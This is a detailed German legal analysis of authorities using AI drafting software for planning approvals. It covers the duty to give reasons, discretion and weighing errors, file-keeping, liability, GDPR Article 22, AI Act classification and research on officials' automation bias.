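§ 39 VwVfG requires written reasons that state the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to its decision. For discretionary decisions, the reasons should also show the considerations on which the authority relied. These must be the authority's actual grounds, so a persuasive text that would fit any similar decision does not meet the requirement.

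An official can sign reasons that someone else wrote. Officials have used standard paragraphs for decades, and courts accept them if they fit the case. An AI draft is acceptable under the same condition. The official has to read the reasons, agree with them and remove any that played no role in the decision. If the draft gives three reasons for a refusal and the official finds only one convincing, the official should remove the other two, even if they make the text look stronger.

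The citations need a separate check, because an invented ruling cannot have been a reason for the decision. In July 2025 the local court in Cologne criticised a lawyer whose AI-written brief cited sources that did not exist. No German court seems to have ruled yet on an approval that an authority drafted with AI.

In the best-known case of 2026, the AI user was a court. VISAGUARD's *Administrative Court of Hesse reveals use of AI in writing judgments* (2026) reports that a 24 June judgment of the Hessian Administrative Court of Appeal on a residence matter contained five web addresses ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The tag proves only that someone found the pages with ChatGPT, and the pages may have been suitable, though VISAGUARD, a law firm with foreign clients, takes the case as an example of how error-prone AI research is. The case does show how easily AI use can be discovered,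 and lawyers will look for similar traces in permits.

The authority can supply missing reasons later, under the same rule that lets it make up for a missed hearing. Wrong reasons matter mainly for discretionary decisions, because a bound decision normally stands if its result is correct.

### Exercising discretion

§ 40 VwVfG limits an authority's discretion, and judges review under § 114 VwGO whether the authority kept to those limits. They check whether it failed to use its discretion at all, chose an outcome the law does not allow, or relied on considerations unrelated to the law's purpose. The Bundestag bill on court procedure would add a heading to § 114 but would not change its text.

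AI can contribute options, earlier cases and arguments. The official must still know that there is a choice, consider the options that matter and choose one for reasons that fit the case. A draft can undermine this even if it contains no false sentences. For example, a wind company might ask for a milder restriction on its turbines because bats were rarely seen at the site, and the draft might state that the standard shutdown "is to be ordered". If the official adopts this wording, a court may conclude that they did not realize they had discretion. Judges often infer this mistake from phrases like "had to be refused".

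Notes about the risk of lawsuits can lead to a different mistake. An authority may consider whether its decision will hold up in court, but saving legal fees is not a purpose of the bat rules. An official who chose the standard shutdown only because the software rated it the safest option in court would be relying on an irrelevant consideration.

In court, the authority may add to its discretionary considerations, but it may not replace them entirely, and it normally cannot exercise discretion for the first time. In 2013 the Federal Administrative Court also required authorities to make clear that such additions change the decision itself and are more than a legal defence. These limits will matter more with AI, because a model can produce additional plausible reasons for a decision within seconds. If the authority did not rely on those reasons when it decided, judges should ask whether it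 has really reconsidered.

### Weighing, and the four ways to get it wrong

In planning approval, the sponsor chooses the route and justifies it, so the authority always starts from someone else's proposal. The Federal Administrative Court describes the authority's task as retracing the sponsor's weighing on the authority's own responsibility. An AI draft adds a second proposal, which may rely largely on the first because the sponsor's documents make up most of the file.

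According to Martini and Finkenzeller (2012), an authority drawing up a municipal development plan has to consider an interest only if it is more than trivial, deserves protection and is recognisable to the planners, either because someone raised it or because it was obvious. The rules for planning approval are similar. In 1969 the Federal Administrative Court listed the errors that violate the duty to weigh interests, and judges still use this list.

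**No weighing** means that the authority does not weigh the interests at all. This can happen even in a decision with eighty pages of reasons, because a draft may treat an open question as settled. The Infrastructure Future Act makes a new motorway a priority interest in the weighing. On that basis, a draft could give the motorway precedence over the farm without discussing the farm. An official who approves that paragraph without examining it has not weighed the two interests.

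**Missing interests.** The authority makes an error if it leaves out an interest that belongs in the weighing. Software can cause this by failing to extract something from a letter or report. AI also makes it more common for the software to find an interest that the official then overlooks. If the program found a farmer's private well in an annex and listed it on a screen the official never opened, the authority can hardly claim that the well was not recognisable. More thorough software can therefore increase what the authority is expected to know.

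**Misjudged weight.** The authority considers an interest but gets its importance wrong. Courts accept as a rule of thumb that a healthy full-time farm can normally survive the loss of about 5% of its land. A draft might apply this rule to a farm that loses 4% and conclude that its existence is not at risk. If the 4% includes the only pasture next to the cowshed, or if the farm was already struggling, the conclusion may be wrong, and the authority may need an expert opinion. The public interest in a project can also get too much weight. A new motorway that the federal road plan lists only as "further need with planning rights" has priority only if it is militarily relevant. A draft that overlooks this condition gives the road priority that parliament did not grant.

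The **balance is disproportionate** when the authority considers all interests and describes each correctly, but reaches a conclusion out of all proportion to them. A bypass that saves drivers one minute would not normally justify destroying a farm and the last breeding site of a rare bird in the district. A language model can make this error because drafts of approvals usually end with a sentence stating that the interests in favour of the project prevail, which reads well after almost any list of disadvantages. Officials should be most suspicious of that sentence because it contains the actual decision.

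As long as the authority avoids these errors, it may give one interest priority over another. It must do this weighing itself, because nobody else will redo it.

### When the decision was made too early

The closest precedent for an official signing a ready-made result is the Federal Administrative Court's flat-glass judgment of 5 July 1974. A city wanted a flat-glass factory close to homes. Before the council adopted the development plan, the city had already committed itself so far to the company that the council had little left to weigh. Martini and Finkenzeller use the name "flat-glass judgment" for the 1969 ruling, but most lawyers mean the 1974 one.

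The court recognised that large projects often need agreements before the formal decision, and that these can bind a council in practice as well as in law. It allowed such early commitments, and the gap they leave in the weighing, only under three conditions. There must be a good reason for deciding early. The body responsible for the plan must have taken part, so that the early decision counts as its own. The early decision must itself meet the standards that apply to the final weighing.

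The judgment applies to AI only by analogy, because it concerns promises to an investor, and an official can delete an AI draft without breaking any promise. But the draft can have a similar effect if nobody has time to reopen the questions it has settled. The second condition fits best. If the software's settings determine which interests receive attention, the people responsible for the approval should have decided on those settings, and the file should show it. Under the third condition, a passage must meet the full standard once the authority adopts it, so nobody can defend a weak one by saying that it was only a draft.

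The analogy does not support a rule against early drafts. Officials have always formed a view before a procedure ends, and a first draft can help them find weak points. It would be a problem if the software wrote the conclusion before the objections arrived and the authority then only looked for ways to reject them. Writing a new draft after the consultation, instead of adding replies to the old one, would reduce this risk.

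### Drafts written by outsiders

For planning approval, parliament has settled part of the question with § 73d VwVfG, the new rule on outside project managers, which it added to the government's bill in June 2026. A project manager may draft the decision, chair the discussion meeting and draft the report on the hearing. The sponsor may suggest who is appointed, so an official who receives such a draft should look carefully at how it treats the sponsor's opponents. If the project manager also uses AI, the authority's staff might not know which parts a person has read.

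§ 73d is too recent to have produced rulings, but courts have dealt with similar situations elsewhere. None of the following cases concerns AI:

- **Planning offices.** Many municipalities have private offices draft the reply to every objection to a development plan. The council may adopt these replies in a single vote. But councillors need access to the objections or to a summary that correctly reflects what they say. If the summary is misleading, the weighing is flawed.
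- **Traffic fines.** In 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that a municipality could not base fines on speed measurements that it had left to a private company's employee. The court wanted the authority to control how the evidence came about. Penalties are a more sensitive matter than permits, so the ruling transfers only in part.
- **Court experts.** A doctor whom a court appoints as an expert may use assistants, but must name them and state what they did, unless their contribution was minor. The doctor also has to form their own judgement. Courts have rejected reports that assistants wrote and the expert merely marked as "agreed".

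The rule for court experts would suit AI drafts well. An authority could state in the file which steps the software carried out, and the official could confirm in their own words what they examined. No statute requires this for permits, though the European rules on human oversight of AI may lead to a similar requirement for some systems.

The planning-office cases show that a council can adopt a hundred replies it did not write, and that an official can adopt a draft prepared by others. In both cases, the result is only as sound as the summary they relied on. For AI drafts, the summary of objections therefore matters more than the quality of the prose.

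### The file

An authority must keep a complete and truthful file. The VwVfG does not state this duty outright, but courts derive it from the rule of law, since nobody can review a decision whose origins are unknown. The rules of procedure for the federal ministries require the file to show at any time how far a case has progressed and how it got there.

It is unsettled how much of the software's work belongs in the file. Keeping only the final text would hide how the decision was made, but keeping every intermediate result could make the important documents hard to find. A sensible minimum would be the software's original draft, the program and model versions, the official's changes, and a note of what the official checked and why they followed or rejected the suggestion. The original draft matters most, because comparing it with the signed decision shows what the official contributed.

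The official must write this note. An automatic note that the official has checked the draft would be worthless as evidence, even if the program generated it correctly after a click.

People involved in a procedure can inspect the file under § 29, as far as they need it to defend their rights. Until the procedure ends, they cannot see drafts of decisions or work that directly prepares them. This exception clearly covers an AI draft, but it is less clear whether it covers a list of extracted facts or a table of objections, which the authority uses months before it drafts anything. The question matters less in planning approval, because the authority has discretion over whether to grant access. An authority that wants to avoid surprises in court could show residents how it has summarised their objections. They would notice a distorted summary at once, and correcting it then would take almost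 no effort.

Once someone sues, the authority must give the court its files, and the claimants can read them. Gaps can count against the authority. If the reasons for the decision mention a comparison of three routes but the file has no record of it, judges may conclude that the comparison never took place. The court procedure bill would let authorities provide electronic files for download, with the court's consent. This would make large amounts of software records easier to submit and easier for claimants' lawyers to search, perhaps with AI.

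### Mistakes that do not bring down the decision

Under § 46 VwVfG, courts do not annul a decision solely because of an error of procedure, form or local jurisdiction if the error obviously did not influence the outcome. The rule applies most readily to bound decisions. If the law required the authority to refuse a permit, for example, a court will not annul the refusal because of a missed hearing. For discretionary decisions, it is seldom obvious that the outcome would have been the same. § 46 does not cover substantive errors, so a permit that allows too much noise is unlawful even if the authority followed the procedure correctly.

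In planning approvals, a weighing error counts only if it was obvious and influenced the result (§ 75(1a) VwVfG). The Infrastructure Future Act bill moved this rule to § 75(2) without weakening it, but the old number still applies to procedures that continue under the old law.

Courts call an error obvious if it follows from objective material such as files, minutes and the written reasons. They do not investigate what the people involved were thinking. AI could change the effect of this test. In the past, nobody could prove that an official had not read a draft. If the system records that someone opened a 300-page draft at 4:02 p.m. and approved it at 4:09 p.m., that is objective evidence that no serious examination took place on that occasion. An authority is still better off keeping such records and taking the time to examine drafts, because a file without any sign of an official's own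 work is also bad evidence.

It used to be easier for authorities to deny that an error had influenced the result. In December 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court held that judges may ignore a weighing error only if there are concrete indications that the authority would have made the same decision without it. It is not enough that the same decision would have been possible. An authority that adopted a draft without examining it will struggle to provide such indications, since it has no considerations of its own to point to.

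Even errors that count rarely end a project, because the authority can usually correct them by adding to the approval or repeating part of the procedure. The main consequence is delay to projects that AI was supposed to speed up. Under the bill, work can continue in the meantime only on parts that the correction obviously does not affect, and only if the authority acts promptly. The authority must reconsider the question with an open mind. If it simply runs the same software on the same file to produce better reasons, a court may find that it has repeated the error.

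Stricter rules apply to projects that need an environmental impact assessment. If a court cannot establish whether certain procedural errors influenced the decision, the Environmental Appeals Act (Umwelt-Rechtsbehelfsgesetz) requires it to presume that they did. UfU slides from July 2026 list a reform of this act among current bills, so the details may change.

Which errors a court reviews depends on who sues. Neighbours of a factory can rely only on rules that protect them, such as noise limits. Owners who would lose land to a motorway can demand a much broader review, because the state may take property only for a lawful project. This review can include mistakes about nature or water, provided that they affect the use of the owners' land. Recognised environmental associations can raise breaches of environmental law. A mistake by the software that harms nobody with a right to sue may therefore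 never reach a court.

The most fundamental mistake would be for no official to examine the case at all. The approval would then be a fully automated administrative act that § 35a does not allow. It would most likely be unlawful but binding until someone challenged it, because the mistake would not be visible from the outside. For a bound permit with the correct result, the authority could argue that the missing human made no difference and that § 46 protects the decision. Judges could reject this argument because § 35a governs who may act and is more than a rule of procedure. For a motorway, the dispute would hardly matter, since an approval would contain weighing errors anyway if nobody had weighed the competing interests.

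### Who pays for the damage

At the Hessian hearing, Langhammer asked about liability for unnoticed AI errors. For the person harmed, the answer is fairly clear. Under § 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the Basic Law, the public body that employs the official pays if the official negligently or deliberately breaches a duty owed to that person. It can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The civil courts decide such claims.

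Proving negligence is harder. Officials are judged by what a conscientious average official would do, so signing without looking would normally be negligent, but trusting a plausible error that no reasonable check would have exposed might not be. The authority can also be at fault for how it organised the work, for example if it introduced the software without testing it, ignored known errors or gave each official too many drafts to check. This kind of fault fits AI better because it concerns the people who decide how the software is used.

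People who could have prevented the damage by challenging the permit in court, but carelessly failed to do so, get no compensation. If the official was merely negligent, claimants must first seek compensation from others. If a panel of judges has found the official's conduct lawful, civil courts usually conclude that the official was not at fault, even if a higher court later finds the conduct unlawful.

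Some rules provide compensation without fault. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice held that a public authority in North Rhine-Westphalia could be liable under the state's law on public order authorities for an accident at a faulty traffic light that had shown green in conflicting directions, even though no official had made a mistake. This is the best German precedent for damage caused by a machine in public service, but applying it to approval software is only an analogy, because a traffic light directs drivers immediately and a draft decision has no effect until someone adopts it.

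A public body that has paid for an error may want to recover the money from whoever caused it. Independent contractors lack the protection that officials have. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2004 that the state can recover damages from them even for slight negligence, unless the contract provides otherwise. An external project manager who passes on an unchecked AI draft therefore risks more than the official who signs it. Whether a software company has to pay depends on its contract with the authority. An authority that downloads open-source software and runs it itself may have no contract with the developers, and would then probably bear the loss alone.

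## What European law adds: data protection and the AI Act

Two European regulations address the human's role in automated decisions more directly than the VwVfG does. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that computers make about people. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and one of its articles covers human oversight. Both apply directly in Germany, but neither was written specifically for projects such as motorways or pipelines, and it is not immediately clear which approvals they cover.

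### When a computer decides about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban, so people don't have to invoke it. Automated decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if European or national law permits them and contains suitable safeguards. For permit decisions, an authority can realistically rely only on such a law.

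According to 2018 guidelines from the European data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The person involved must look at all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. The guidelines left open what happens when one organisation calculates a result and another formally decides, which the Court later settled in a case about credit scores.

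#### The SCHUFA judgment

A bank refused a customer a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the customer asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Hesse's data protection commissioner did not intervene, so the customer sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers the score itself.

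In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court worked through the conditions of Article 22 in order:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the probability that somebody will repay a loan.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, because it was profiling, which means evaluating personal aspects of someone by automated means.
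3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Here the Court looked at what the bank did with the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a score that was too low led to a refusal in almost all cases. If the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the customer.

SCHUFA had therefore made an automated decision by calculating the score, even though a bank employee could in theory have granted the loan. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA did know, but would not have to explain it to the customer.

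The mathematician and data protection officer Neiling (2026) writes in *Entscheidungsunterstützung im Lichte der KI-Verordnung* that with a low score, the preparation has gone so far that a human no longer really decides. In Neiling's view, Article 22 of the GDPR normally does not apply to decision support, but this assumes that a qualified person thoroughly examines the individual case and thinks over the system's suggestions.

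#### Testing a draft permit

Suppose a farmer who runs his business in his own name applies for a permit for a large pig barn. The software compares the odour forecast with the distance to the nearest houses and drafts a refusal. The refusal has legal effects for him, the file contains his personal data, and nobody in the office can remember a colleague departing from a draft. A court that followed the SCHUFA judgment could treat the draft itself as an automated decision.

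The comparison with SCHUFA has limits. A bank employee cannot recalculate a score, which is a single number, but a draft decision sets out conditions, facts and references, so an official can check each step and disagree with one of them. The gap in protection that worried the Court is also smaller, because the authority runs the software itself and has to answer the farmer's questions. It matters less that SCHUFA assessed a person and the software assesses a barn, because Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling" and so does not require profiling.

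The rate at which officials accept drafts unchanged is ambiguous evidence of how carefully they review them. If they accept 98 out of 100, the software may be excellent or the staff inattentive. The Court did not ask whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate, so an authority cannot defend itself by showing that its software is good. File notes that show its officials examined the cases protect it better.

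In planning approval, the closest parallel to a credit score may be a single passage of the draft. If the software estimates from land, income and debts whether a farm will survive the loss of a field, it is evaluating a person's economic situation, which the GDPR's definition of profiling expressly mentions. If an official copies the estimate into the weighing of interests without examining it, the farmer can argue that a computer decided about his livelihood. It is unclear whether a court would assess one passage of an approval separately in this way.

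Since no law authorises automated approvals, a refusal that falls under Article 22 would breach the GDPR. The farmer could complain to the data protection authority, claim damages, or raise the breach in a lawsuit against the refusal, although it is unsettled whether the breach alone is enough to annul the refusal.

He could also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. On 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check must explain intelligibly which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a formula is not enough. An authority that uses a language model can show the documents, the instructions and the output, but it would find it much harder to explain why the model gave one report more weight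 than another.

#### Where the GDPR does not help

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to many of the applications that authorities now process with AI. The GDPR protects people, and the applicant for a hydrogen pipeline or a chemical plant is normally a company, which cannot invoke Article 22 even if nobody at the authority has read its application. The GDPR also does not apply where the software processes no personal data, for example when it compares wind turbine hub heights across documents.

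The position of neighbours is less clear. Their objections contain personal data, such as addresses and sometimes illnesses, but the permit is a decision about the factory, and its effect on each neighbour depends on how close they live. If a permit condition limits the plant's noise at night outside one family's bedroom window, that family has a much better argument than a resident two kilometres away.

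The rule may change because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Is an approval assistant a high-risk system?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. For SPARK, the provider would probably be the ministry or one of its contractors, and the deployer would be the approval authority. An authority that adapts the code for a high-risk purpose can become a provider itself. The Act largely exempts open-source software, but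 SPARK, which is published on openCode, would not be exempt if it is high-risk.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. Only the annex matters for approval software. Its list of purposes, in eight areas, is exhaustive (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026).

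The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) for consultation in May 2026. According to their general part, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

#### The entries that come close

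The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of networks such as roads, gas and electricity, for example software that regulates the pressure in a gas pipeline. An approval assistant does not fit this description because its work ends before the pipeline exists. A safety distance it overlooks could endanger people years later, and the amended definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does include components whose failure endangers health and safety. However, the software would still have to be part of operating the network.

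Another entry covers systems that authorities use to evaluate whether natural persons are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services" (European Union, 2024). Among planning decisions, a building permit for a family house comes closest to fitting this entry. The applicants are natural persons, and Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission counts housing among the essential services in its remarks on credit checks. But a permit is hardly assistance, because it removes a legal obstacle to something that the owners then pay for themselves. Applicants for motorways and factories are normally companies, so the entry does not cover those cases.

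The entry on justice best describes what SPARK does. It covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A planning approval authority hears both sides and rules on objections, somewhat like a court, but it belongs to the executive and takes instructions from a ministry. The same software could therefore be high-risk when used by the court that reviews an approval but not when used by the authority that issued it.

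The strongest argument against a high-risk classification is that EU lawmakers listed administrative applications where they wanted to include them. The entry on migration covers AI that helps examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. A residence permit is an administrative act just like a building permit, so the omission of building permits looks deliberate. The reasons given for the 2026 amendments support this reading. In the explanation of why companies and authorities may process sensitive data to correct biases in AI systems that are not high-risk, tools for assessing applications for public permits and licences are given as an example of such systems.

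Software that helps officials approve roads, pipelines and industrial plants is probably not high-risk under the AI Act's current annex. There is a good argument for extending the annex to cover it, because the Act is supposed to protect fundamental rights and a planning approval can lead to a farmer losing his land, which is a more serious interference than many benefit decisions. The Commission can add purposes to the annex, but only within the eight existing areas.

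Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so the same code can be high-risk when used for something else. An immigration office that downloaded SPARK and used it to examine residence applications would need to meet the high-risk requirements. The same could apply to an authority that used AI to analyse the system's logs to find out which officials work slowly, because Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance.

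### Why decision preparation is not a "preparatory task"

If a court did place building permits under the entry on public services, the provider of an approval assistant might invoke the exception in Article 6(3). Under this exception, a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in earlier decisions, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

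Under the Commission's draft, software does not qualify for the last option merely because it prepares decisions that a human makes, though German officials may assume it does. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and a provider cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring it. A task is preparatory only if it takes place before the actual assessment and supplies general information. In the Commission's view, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates the case plays a decisive role in the decision.

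Applied to the functions of an approval assistant, these criteria would probably lead to the following results:

| Function | Exception available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converting scans into text, filing them in fixed folders, finding duplicates | Yes | Narrow procedural task |
| Reporting missing documents | Probably | The Commission accepts systems that flag incomplete forms for return to the applicant |
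| Listing relevant provisions and internal guidelines | Yes | General information, no evaluation of the case |
| Sorting objections by legal weight | No | Value judgement about material for the decision |
| Checking whether the facts meet a legal condition | No | Evaluation of the case |
| Draft decision | No | Specific recommendation |

Providers cannot get the harmless functions classified separately by splitting the software into modules. If the modules together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system. A completeness check that feeds its results into the draft would then share the draft's classification. An authority that installed only the completeness check would be in a better position.

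The Commission is right to look at what the system is built to produce, because the provider has to classify the system before anyone uses it and cannot know how diligent each official will be. This reading can be criticised as too strict, since the exception is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome, and an official who works through every step of a draft may make the same decision they would have made without it.

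A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the database entry but kept both duties. National supervisors can review the assessment and impose penalties if a provider has misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### What a high-risk system would need

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge must be able to:

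- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system.

For a wind farm, this would mean the official knows that the software takes the type of residential area from the noise report without checking it against the development plan. A warning about this beside the noise limit would do more for oversight than a general notice that AI can make mistakes. But Article 14 is mostly a rule about design. It sets no minimum time for reading a draft and does not require the official to open the file. It requires a second person to confirm the result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance.

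As deployer, the approval authority would have duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. It would have to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would also have to inform its staff, and tell the people concerned that it uses the system for decisions about them. It would have to keep the system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. That minimum would be too short for planning approval, because the logs from the first checks could be gone before anyone could sue.

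Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system (Article 27). The assessment describes how and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could cause, who oversees it and what happens if something goes wrong. Since the 2026 amendments, authorities may refer to the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR instead of repeating it.

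Article 86 of the AI Act would be the most useful provision for the farmer. It entitles people to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. § 39 VwVfG already guarantees reasons for the decision, but not an explanation of the system's role. The right under Article 86 does not apply if approval assistants are not high-risk.

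### Dates and supervisors

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are finished (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; duty to train staff |
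| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of content from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for purposes listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products and their safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | Latest date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

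If SPARK were high-risk and already in use before December 2027, its provider and the authorities would have until August 2030 to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. A significant change to the design would end this grace period. Replacing the language model might count as such a change, so an authority that wants current models could not rely on the grace period.

Two duties under the AI Act apply regardless of the risk class. Authorities must take measures to develop their staff's AI skills, although since July 2026 they no longer have to ensure a particular level. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This probably covers drafts from approval software, and if so, lawyers may find it easier to show which parts of a permit came from a machine.

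Article 50 also requires a visible label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The label is unnecessary if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A published planning approval might fall under this rule, but the authority would not have to label it if an official had checked the draft. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published on 12 November 2026, likewise put more weight on who actually controls the content than on the label.

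Germany's main supervisor for the AI Act is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates electricity, gas and telecommunications networks, which shares the work with other market surveillance authorities. It also grants planning approval for long power lines that cross state borders, so it could have to supervise software that its own officials use. The federal data protection commissioner supervises federal authorities under the GDPR, and the commissioners of the Länder supervise state authorities.

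Each federal authority makes the first classification of its own AI systems under the Act, according to the Bundesregierung's (2025) answer of 21 November 2025 to the Left party. The results appear in a public register, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI). Authorities can get help from a service desk at the Bundesnetzagentur and from an advisory centre that the government is still setting up.

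### The government's answer of 27 August 2026

The AfD group in the Bundestag asked what criteria the government applies beyond the general law. On the questions that matter most for approvals, the government's answer, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (27 August 2026), mostly refers to statutes.

The German government was asked how it distinguishes AI that assists, AI that prepares decisions, and partial or full automation. It replied that it follows the relevant provisions of the AI Act. But the Act contains no such scale and does not define where preparation ends. It classifies systems by purpose, and a translation tool and a program that drafts motorway approvals can fall into the same class.

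The questioners also asked how the government prevents human oversight from being reduced to signing off on AI results. The government referred to Article 14 of the AI Act, under which the assessment depends on the system. Article 14 probably does not help with approval software, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and even to those not before December 2027. Until then, the duties in German administrative law are the main protection against rubber-stamping. The government mentioned them only in general terms, when asked about legal remedies.

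The AfD group had also asked how the government tells whether a human's involvement is only formal or actually affects the decision. This question is central to both the SCHUFA judgment and § 35a VwVfG. The government gave no test in its reply. It cited § 35a, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and the severity of the interference with fundamental rights, and said that it continuously reviews which areas are suitable.

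The government's most concrete requirement is that AI-supported procedures be traceable, with reasons and a record in the file. Users must check all results on their merits and edit them if necessary. This is a clear standard, and an official who releases drafts unread violates it. But the government did not say how thorough the check must be or how an authority should verify it. When asked about the risk that ministries apply different standards, it answered that the law ensures uniformity.

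The government stated that the existing liability rules continue to apply because AI-supported decisions are always individual decisions for which a human has final responsibility. It did not address cases in which the human is only formally responsible.

The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover approval software, and Article 22 of the GDPR covers only some cases. That leaves the general duties of the VwVfG, most of which parliament wrote for officials who draft their own decisions. This weakens the reasonable argument that a government should not write a second set of rules alongside these three laws.

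#### The federal guidelines

The government also referred to its guidelines for AI in the federal administration (*Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*), which date from 27 March 2025 and were jointly agreed by the ministries. It describes them as general guardrails and recommendations for responsible use. The AfD group asked how binding such criteria are, but the government did not answer that part of the question. Several ministries also have their own instructions for staff.

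These guidelines are therefore too general to explain how an official at the Federal Railway Authority should check a draft approval. A binding instruction could do so in a page, for example by requiring officials to compare every limit value with its original source and to write the reasons for discretionary choices themselves. The federal academy for public administration already offers AI courses in which staff could practise this.

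The guidelines and the August answer concern only the federal administration. They are relevant to the pilot at the Federal Trunk Road Authority, while Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia have to set their own rules for pipelines and industrial plants.

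## Whether officials catch the system's mistakes

German law relies on an official to find and correct mistakes in the draft. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often German approval officials do this with software like SPARK. But researchers have run experiments on similar work, such as advising people on welfare rules, reviewing court files and matching social media posts to German criminal law. The results vary widely and seem to depend largely on how easily people can check the advice they get.

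*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes psychological research on two kinds of error people can make when they rely on automation. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice, such as a noise limit for the wrong type of area. In an error of omission, they miss a problem that the software did not flag, such as a spring that appears only in wet years.

### Automation bias and selective acceptance

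Before language models, researchers mostly tested how people respond to numerical predictions. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants judged teachers whose predicted performance contradicted other evidence about them. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias.

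The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants didn't favour the algorithm either, and the ethnic pattern did not appear. The researchers suspected that the Dutch benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. These results are only partly reassuring, because people who trust an algorithm as much as an expert may still trust both too much.

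According to *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers using a realistic mock system for predicting crime trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

Automation bias and selective acceptance lead to different mistakes. An official with automation bias accepts a wrong noise limit no matter whom it benefits. An official who accepts advice selectively, and who thinks the bypass is long overdue, lets a mistake in the road's favour pass but corrects one that favours the farmer. This official may change many drafts and look diligent in the statistics, although all the changes favour the same side. Checking the sources more carefully would help against automation bias. Selective acceptance is harder to deal with, and a second reader with a different view of the project would probably help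 more.

The same person can favor AI advice that confirms their view and still defer to advice that contradicts it. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on diagnosing one's own illness with AI, participants became much more confident when the AI's diagnosis matched theirs, but their confidence did not fall to a comparable extent when it differed. Yet many also dropped their own diagnosis when the AI suggested a different one, which is consistent with automation bias.

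### What happens when a language model is wrong

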